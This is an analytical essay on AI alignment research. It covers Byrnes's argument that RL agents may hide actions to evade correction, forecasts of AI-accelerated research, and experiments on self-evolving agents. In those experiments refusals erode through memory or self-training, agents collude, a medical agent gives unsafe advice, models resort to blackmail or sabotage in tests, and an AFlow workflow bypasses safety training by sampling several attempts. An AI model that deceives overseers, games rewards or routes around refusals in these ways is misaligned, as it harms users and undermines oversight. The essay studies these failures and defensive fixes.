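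Silver and Sutton could answer that the user would notice the paint shaker and correct the agent. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today and will keep working long enough for companies to make a lot of money. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Shorter goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour, would reduce the agent's incentive to do this, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that makes it attractive.

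An agent will be weak at first, and if people catch and punish its early attempts at manipulation, it may come to value honest feedback before it is capable of anything worse. Byrnes would answer that the same training also rewards manipulation that nobody catches. His argument shows that Silver and Sutton have no good reason to expect their proposal to produce a trustworthy agent, though it does not show that every such agent would turn out ruthless.

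In December 2025 Byrnes called for a field of research on designing reward functions, which are a tiny part of an agent's code but have an enormous effect. For example, if programmers swap the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm will become extremely good at losing. Yet he estimates in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. He sees the same imbalance in the parts of neuroscience closest to AI, where researchers concentrate on how the brain learns from reward and mostly ignore the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce much of that reward.

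His main reason for hope is that most people care about others and follow social norms, even though, by his account, human brains run on reinforcement learning. His companion essay, *Reward Function Design* (2025), takes this as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist. He guesses that the relevant part of the human one would amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. He also suspects that it depends on a person's thoughts as well as their actions, which might let it discourage a planned deception, even one that nobody would ever discover. Nobody yet knows how to write such a function for an AI.

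One reader replied that language models need this research too, because few researchers compare different reward functions to see how each affects a model's alignment. If the problems are similar enough, researchers could run many of the first experiments on language models, and the results would be useful even if brain-like AGI never arrived.

### Byrnes's view in 2026

Byrnes still expects powerful AI to come from a new learning algorithm, but his recent argument relies less on that prediction. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he describes two ways to reach superintelligence. If language models keep getting most of their abilities from imitation, he thinks they will fall short and something else will reach it. Alternatively, someone may modify language models to go far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require them to choose actions mainly for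 their results, as a reinforcement learner does. He thinks the AI would be ruthless by default in both cases, so researchers who reject his prediction about language models still have to answer his warning about alignment.

In the comments, Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented science and industry in such conditions, with no outside teacher. He thinks today's models could not, because they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. That selection would have to depend on what works, and over the centuries it would replace whatever the models had learned from people.

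A reader objected that human inventors also care about results without being ruthless, and that models might imitate that restraint. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. This is the most testable part of his case. If a language-model agent could keep learning an unfamiliar field for months and still behave well, both his doubts about language models and his warning about ruthlessness would be much weaker.

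In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, written around the middle of the year, Byrnes estimated that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information a model gains, even if it used half of the training compute. He largely agreed with a reader who pointed out that a model's goals and habits of reasoning may take up very little information and still matter most for alignment. He also thinks this small amount of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious alignment problems, which is a bad sign if companies keep adding more.

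When another reader asked whether his view of the risk from language models had changed, he said it had not. He still considers brain-like AGI scarier, more neglected and more likely to cause a catastrophe, but he also wants "way more work" on the risks from language models.

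## Forecasts of which kind of system will become transformative first

Byrnes's timetable assumes that language models will stall and that a new learning algorithm will overtake them. Language models show little sign of stalling so far. As of December 2026, systems built on them look by far the most likely to become transformative first, possibly within two years. But the leading systems owe much of their recent progress to reinforcement learning and to AI that does AI research, so the first transformative system could be both a language model and an open-ended learner. The forecast therefore only partly supports the alignment field's concentration on language models.

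### The pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has changed forecasters' views more than any other evidence. Staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. They reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, and they interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

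The public part of this estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

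METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

If the guess is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms must triple for total progress to double, since 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, so progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor.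 Tripling that progress therefore takes nine times the labor. She estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speedup at about twelve times.

The assessment covers one company and one kind of system. It measures how fast language models are improving, and a method can improve quickly until shortly before it reaches a limit. METR looked for bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration and found none, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Well-specified tasks are also the ones that reinforcement learning against a checker improves most. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress on most of the metrics it examined accelerated when reasoning models appeared. It found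 no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

Another possible explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic is a late gain from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index, across the whole industry, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger has kept up since, points out that this was really an acceleration in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but only in late 2025, so each company's rate of improvement has roughly doubled once. METR thinks other causes mattered more than AI's contribution in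 late 2025, but that AI's contribution has grown since. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to choose between these accounts, but on either one, something other than imitating human text is driving the improvement.

### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

For pretraining, there is now a direct measurement. On November 22, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their average surprise at each token of text they have not seen:

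$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity OpenAI had measured for 13 models on a sample of its own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

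This weakens the idea that pretraining has reached its limit, though there was a good case for that idea a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

The sudden break may also have a mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it is a poor basis for long extrapolations. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an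 artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code was small.

Prediction has improved sharply, but two broader measures of capability show no matching jump yet in what finished models can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on December 5 that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which a measure of prediction one token at a time would miss. This hypothesis fits the history of reasoning models, which gained much by writing longer chains of thought.

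### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which they define as the point when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which would surely count as transformative.

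They start from METR's figures. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their methods for getting from there to a date give fairly similar answers:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
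| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on data about the same company and several leave out the further speedup from automation, so they can share the same errors. They also all estimate when language models will be able to replace researchers by assuming that current trends continue. They offer no separate evidence that the trends will continue or that no other kind of system will do so first.

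The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in the summer. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Even the most aggressive version of their model at that point gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November, and they have not settled on an explanation for the miss. Since they were this surprised within three months, they could be surprised again, in either direction.

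### How the doubts of 2025 have fared

Byrnes's 2025 comparison of language models to search engines looks wrong. Cotra estimates that language models let researchers do ten days' work in one, and the comparison fails even if her estimate is several times too high. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, also expected too little. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

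Byrnes compared the brain's learning algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which a proof written with AI settled in November 2026. His logical point still holds, since the long failure to find a proof didn't mean that one was out of reach. But the proof also suggests that if the brain's learning algorithm is another hard problem that people have failed to solve, AI built on language models may be what solves it. In that case, such systems would already be doing some of the most valuable research in the world before the new algorithm existed.

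Mathematics is a favorable case, however, because a program can check a proof quickly and a correct proof stays correct. Testing a new learning algorithm requires training a system with it, which may be very expensive, and a good idea can look bad in a small experiment. Success on famous conjectures is therefore stronger evidence that language models can search for ideas than that they will soon find such an algorithm.

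None of the evidence from 2026 tests Byrnes's narrower claim that language models cut off from people could not build up a new body of knowledge. Anthropic's researchers choose many of the problems, and its developers keep training new models. But a system may not need to be independent of people to transform the world. If companies retrain their models every few months and the models do most of the research in between, the combination could be transformative even though a single isolated model would eventually get stuck.

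### How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who think that powerful AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. He argues that even if language models can't become powerful enough, that should give little reassurance. He asks how new the paradigm has to be, and how long new paradigms usually take to develop.

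Alexander relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so an advance of similar size should take about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance as large as deep learning should take about 16. These are middle estimates. He also gives a 25% chance that the smaller advance will arrive within three years, and the same chance that the larger one will arrive within five.

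The figures follow from a simple assumption. Let an era last $L$ years in total, and let $T$ be the number of years so far. Assume that we happen to be looking at a random moment in the era, so that $T/L$ is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The era ends within $t$ more years if $L \le T+t$, which is the same as $T/L \ge T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is

$$P = 1-\frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

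For $T=9$ and $t=3$, this is 3/12, or 25%. For $T=16$ it reaches 25% after 5.3 years.

| Advance to be matched | Years so far | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The last column is less alarming than the part Alexander emphasizes. By the same rule, there is a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as important as the transformer. The estimate for short waits is more robust than the one for long waits. If breakthroughs of that size arrived at random, once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's figure, but the chance of waiting more than 27 years would be only 5%.

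The assumption of a random moment is hard to defend, because people are asking when the era of language models will end in response to their success. Alexander notes that new ideas may get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI is beginning to help them, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule implies. He later argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. That seems right, but it suggests the next paradigm will come later, because it takes longer to show that a method works when nobody funds it.

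Alexander also expects a quick recovery if scaling stops working. He thinks companies would spend a few months trying existing proposals and then resume progress. This would be faster than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, much of which went into scaling up, because companies would already have the computing power. His forecast is weakest in assuming that good proposals will be available. In his own list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, from modern deep learning. If he is right about the recovery, though, alignment researchers would have only those few months, plus training time, to learn how a very different system behaves.

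Alexander wrote about when powerful AI will arrive, but the same formula gives a rough idea of which kind will arrive first. If language models become transformative in two years, the chance that anyone will have invented something as new as the transformer by then is 2/11, or 18%. If they need five years, it is 5/14, or 36%, and if they need ten, it is a little over half. The new method would also have to be developed and scaled up, so its chance of becoming transformative first is lower than these numbers. If language models never become transformative, the new method will be first however long it takes. The outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly language models become transformative, which is why METR's estimate matters so much.

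### Those who expect something else

The skeptics disagree about how much has to change. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but will not be a language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn mostly from their own experience, though they think current technology is enough to start.

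The events of 2026 count against LeCun and Marcus more than against Silver and Sutton. Language models have progressed further than someone who considered them the wrong approach should have expected. Much of that progress came from models that attempt problems and learn from the results, so Silver and Sutton could reasonably cite it as support for their own view.

Some researchers who work on language models also have doubts about particular abilities. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them to imagine that superintelligence had still not transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, a company that develops open models, pictured AI that excels at everything people turn into a benchmark or training environment but falls short in the real world, with continual learning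 unsolved. He thought this unlikely and said that reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after about a month. In this scenario, research would keep getting held up wherever the model was weakest.

Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten wondered how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, language models could surpass human researchers and still be a poor design compared with later systems. Becoming transformative first would then matter mainly because language models would be in charge of finding their successor. The people who had aligned them would need them to align that successor too.

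### A language model that is also open-ended

The ingredients of the current method have changed, though forecasts usually treat it as a single thing. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still considers pretraining central. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he holds that the many other methods in use are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

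A model may need pretraining before it can do anything at all, yet get its latest abilities and some of its goals from learning by trial and error. As with AlphaGo, the training of such a model could count as open-ended even if the released model would not.

AI that does AI research may further blur the distinction between language models and open-ended learners. A company's models can all have fixed weights while its research process keeps changing, as models help design the training of their successors. If we treat the successive algorithms and models as artifacts, the process as a whole could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, provided that human researchers can still learn from what it produces. The process also becomes more like a self-directed learner as the models choose more of the experiments.

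Observers disagree about how far this has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes some who think full automation is on the way and others who see only a mundane extension of existing software tools. If the second group is right, people still choose the direction of research, and the process is no more open-ended than science has always been. METR's estimate supports the first group on speed, but a large speedup in carrying out people's ideas would not show that the models are choosing the ideas.

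Safety policy could push the leading systems toward open-ended learning. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each limit until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company that reached the limit would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to look for better ways to train models.

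## Experiments on whether alignment lasts when systems keep learning

If leading systems become more like open-ended learners, alignment training before release will be much less useful unless its effects last while the system keeps learning. Since 2025 several research groups have tested whether they last, using language-model agents. Safety usually got worse. In one test it did so after an agent had worked through a few easy problems. But the experiments are short, some measure something other than alignment, and none starts from a model with the best alignment training now available. They show that alignment can wear off, but not how often it would in a well-trained system.

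### Agents that train themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of tests, reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that turns harmful without anyone intending it, and looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task).

To study changes to weights, the researchers examined Absolute-Zero, a self-directed learning method in which one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them. They tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, before and after self-training. All responded less safely to harmful requests afterward. The researchers also ran 200 steps of the training themselves, testing the models every 10 steps, and saw safety decline gradually. The self-generated training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

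These results are weak evidence about whether post-training lasts, because several of the models started as base models, without the usual safety post-training. Two other systems are more informative. AgentGen started from the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B and learned from planning tasks in environments it had generated. Its score on a safety test for agents also fell. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practicing the steps where it recently failed. At first it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but after training itself, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

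It is unclear how much of this is due to the agents choosing their own tasks. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had found by 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. To isolate the effect of self-direction, researchers would need to give a second copy of each model the same amount of training on tasks that people chose.

### Agents that only remember

An agent's behavior can also change a lot while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, work on real software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused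 nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in working harmful code.

The experiment compared an agent with no added text to one given the strategies it had learned, so it can't separate the effect of those strategies from the effect of adding any long piece of coding advice to the prompt. If advice written by a person had the same effect, the problem would come from long prompts rather than from learning.

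In another test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories for agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each set made a shortcut look successful. The medical agent, for instance, had memories of reassuring patients with good results. When a user reported being shot, it offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave no unsafe answers without the memories, but an average of about 72% of their answers were unsafe with them.

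That figure measures how the models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would acquire it. Shao and colleagues also ran a longer simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Its behavior seemed stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted a customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating, and it apparently concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. One event could plausibly spoil an agent this way, but the researchers asked only ten test questions at each check. Ten safe answers out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so the agent could have been getting worse well before round 60.

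Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, proposed that such sudden changes are typical. An agent's training governs its behavior at first, but once breaking the rules has been rewarded often enough, recent experience governs it instead, and the change reinforces itself. Their agents, too, learned only from a text record of past actions and rewards in the prompt.

The test used mathematics problems that an agent could solve either by running code, which took 0.7 units off its score, or by reasoning alone, which took off 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Running code therefore raised the expected score only if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. In round five, the agent was given five easy problems before the hard ones.

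The researchers used a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and trained two copies to use code when appropriate. One copy learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The other learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. These are the results on the hard problems:

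| Model | Code use at start | Code use in round 5 | Accuracy at start | Accuracy in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

All the percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, on which chance would typically move a score by about 4 points. The untrained Qwen model's small drop in accuracy could therefore be noise, but the trained copies' drops of 13 and 14 points probably aren't. Han and colleagues suggest that alignment training can make the collapse worse, because both trained copies ended up less accurate than the untrained model. However, the gap is only 1 point for DPO and 5 for GRPO, so the safer conclusion is that the copies lost the benefit of their training.

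Whether this counts as misalignment is also debatable. The agent sensibly skipped the code on easy problems, then mistakenly did the same on hard ones, and nobody was deceived or harmed. But an agent would be making the same mistake if it learned to skip a safety check because the check had been unnecessary five times in a row.

Alignment failures caused by an agent's stored memory are easier to undo than those caused by changes to its weights, because an operator can delete the memory and get the original agent back. Deleting it is less useful if the agent also needs that memory to do its job well.

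### Learning from other agents

Han and colleagues' second set of tests used groups of eight agents, each running a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The agents repeatedly decided whether to collude. In one game, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After every round, all the agents saw what the others had done.

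Training against collusion reduced it at first. When collusion needed four agents, the untrained model colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over the next three rounds, the rates rose when collusion needed two or four agents and fell, often to nearly zero, when it needed six or eight.

The starting rate matters because an agent that joins needs at least three of the other seven to join as well. If each of them independently does so 57.1% of the time, collusion succeeds about 87% of the time, well above break-even. At 35.7% it succeeds about 48% of the time, almost exactly break-even. The group trained with GRPO therefore started close to a tipping point, where one round of successful collusion by chance could lead to more. In a run that the researchers traced in detail, five of its agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight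 in the third.

The training had not gone far enough to make collusion a poor choice for the agents, so the test mainly shows how partially aligned agents behave when they can see that breaking the rule benefits them. The label "colluding" also makes the behavior sound worse than it was, since in the traced run it meant sharing information, and refusing meant withholding it.

The effects of DPO training lasted in the researchers' final test, though they had not in another setting. Groups of eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. An agent broke the rules if it proposed a change in the wrong direction or no change at all. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GPT-4.1-mini broke the rules more often as the rounds went on. The copy trained with DPO was tested in 87 scenarios that were not part of its training,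 and its rate stayed low throughout. Perhaps this rule was easier to keep because an agent could tell what it required in any scenario. The result contradicts the researchers' general claim that the benefits of alignment "erode rapidly".

### Searching for better designs

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and search for better ways to use it. Shao and colleagues did this with AFlow, which automatically revises an agent's workflow. They started with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that wrote an answer in a single step, then ran AFlow for 20 rounds to raise the agent's score on coding problems. The best workflow made three separate attempts and then chose among them. With this seemingly harmless workflow, refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

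The model may not have become more willing to help. If the model refuses each attempt 36.3% of the time, independently, and the final step returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, the workflow would refuse $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of requests, close to the 5.6% observed. The attempts are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. But if this is roughly what happened, the search had produced a workflow that bypassed the model's safety training without weakening it. The number of attempts would not affect a filter that screened each request before the first attempt.

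AFlow selected workflows only for their coding scores. Rosser and Foerster's AgentBreeder searches over designs for teams of language-model agents and can select for both capability and safety. Its explicit incentive includes part of what its designers want, and the results were much better. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a 79.4% "safety uplift" from this search. A relative gain of that size would raise a score of 50 to about 90, but a score of 10 only to about 18, so its importance depends on the starting score. Rosser and Foerster also found capable but unsafe designs when they searched for them.

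The comparison suggests that automatic redesign need not make an agent less safe if the search also selects for safety. However, the two teams used different models and tests, so a useful follow-up would run the same search twice, with and without safety in the score. The follow-up would also need a separate safety test not used in the selection, since a search may find designs that do well only on the benchmark used to select them.

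Shao and colleagues' tests of tools have less to do with learning. Agents wrote small programs for one task and reused them in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models and 25 cases, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time. A separate test used 371 samples of software with hidden malicious code, and the best of six models refused to turn the software into a tool only 7.3% of the time. When the researchers asked that model to check whether the software was safe, it refused 69% of the time, which suggests that much of the failure came from not checking. These are serious security problems, and reuse can spread a flaw, but an agent that never learned anything could write or accept the same bad code.

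### What simple fixes recover

For memory and workflows, Shao and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the prompt. They told agents to treat memories as references and to make independent decisions, and they told the step that chose among attempts to pay attention to safety. The results were partial:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
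| Misleading experiences in memory | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In each case the instruction recovered roughly a quarter of what the agent had lost. Where self-training had changed a model's weights, the researchers added a brief round of safety training afterward, but the share of safe responses from one Absolute-Zero model rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%. These were simple first attempts, so better repairs might still work.

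*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes stronger precautions for self-improving agents. It suggests adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new version must pass before it can produce the next, which would make safety part of the selection, as in AgentBreeder. The paper also recommends that people be able to see everything the system does, but describes this visibility as clearly inadequate once a system changes its own weights.

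*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools. Such an agent might remove safety restrictions written into the harness, so the developers put every safeguard in parts that the agent could not change. This is probably the most useful precaution for self-evolving agents today, because it doesn't depend on the agent staying aligned. It protects against fewer kinds of harm as the agent gets more freedom to act outside the sandbox.

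By autumn 2026 the problem had become a small research area. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) is about why failures persist in self-improving agents and how the agents recover. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) covers how to classify, discover and evaluate the risks.

### How far better alignment training generalizes

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since improved their training methods. The best evidence that such improvements might last comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They trained Claude on advice about users' ethical dilemmas, and the improvement carried over to dilemmas that Claude faced itself. This training used only 3 million tokens, whereas training on staged dilemmas like those in the test took about 28 times as much text to produce a similar improvement.

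When Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, as in the full procedure, the trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on staged dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore do well on a familiar test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations, which is the weakness that matters most for a system that keeps meeting new ones.

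The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues made survived later reinforcement learning, but the test was mild. They used small Claude models, and the later training tasks rewarded harmless behavior, which reinforced the alignment training. A self-evolving agent may learn from rewards that work against its alignment training, as Han and colleagues' agents did. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in tasks that encouraged such exploitation.

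In their test of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model may partly detach from the character it has learned to play. If an agent that rewrites its own instructions gave itself a new role, it might move away from its alignment training in the same way, though they didn't test this.

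Other attempts at broad alignment training have had mixed results. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness improved behavior on many other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. After 100 training steps that rewarded beneficial traits, the model improved in subject areas left out of the training and was harder to corrupt by assigning it a bad persona. The method worked much less well on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

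Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since they described the methods that worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt barely helped. Alignment training can generalize widely, but developers can't yet count on it, which is a bigger problem for an open-ended system than for a fixed model.

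Repairing a system's alignment repeatedly might be an alternative to finding training that lasts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

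If such repairs take so few resources, a developer could run one after every major change to a learning system. But they would work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure, and an open-ended system might develop others. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether a repair lasts once a model starts learning again.

### Using open-ended learning for safety

Open-ended learning has also contributed to safety research. Rainbow Teaming (2024), an early example, uses a search method from that field to find varied prompts that make a language model misbehave, so that developers can train against them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies another method from the field to an agent that learns the wrong goal.

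Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can happen when two goals lead to the same behavior during nearly all of training. Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, and the cheese is almost always in the same corner of a maze. The mouse might learn to find cheese or to go to that corner, and its average reward in training would be nearly the same either way.

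*Regret* is the gap between the best possible result in an environment and the result the agent gets. If $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the average reward of an agent with strategy $\pi$ in environment $\theta$, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta).$$

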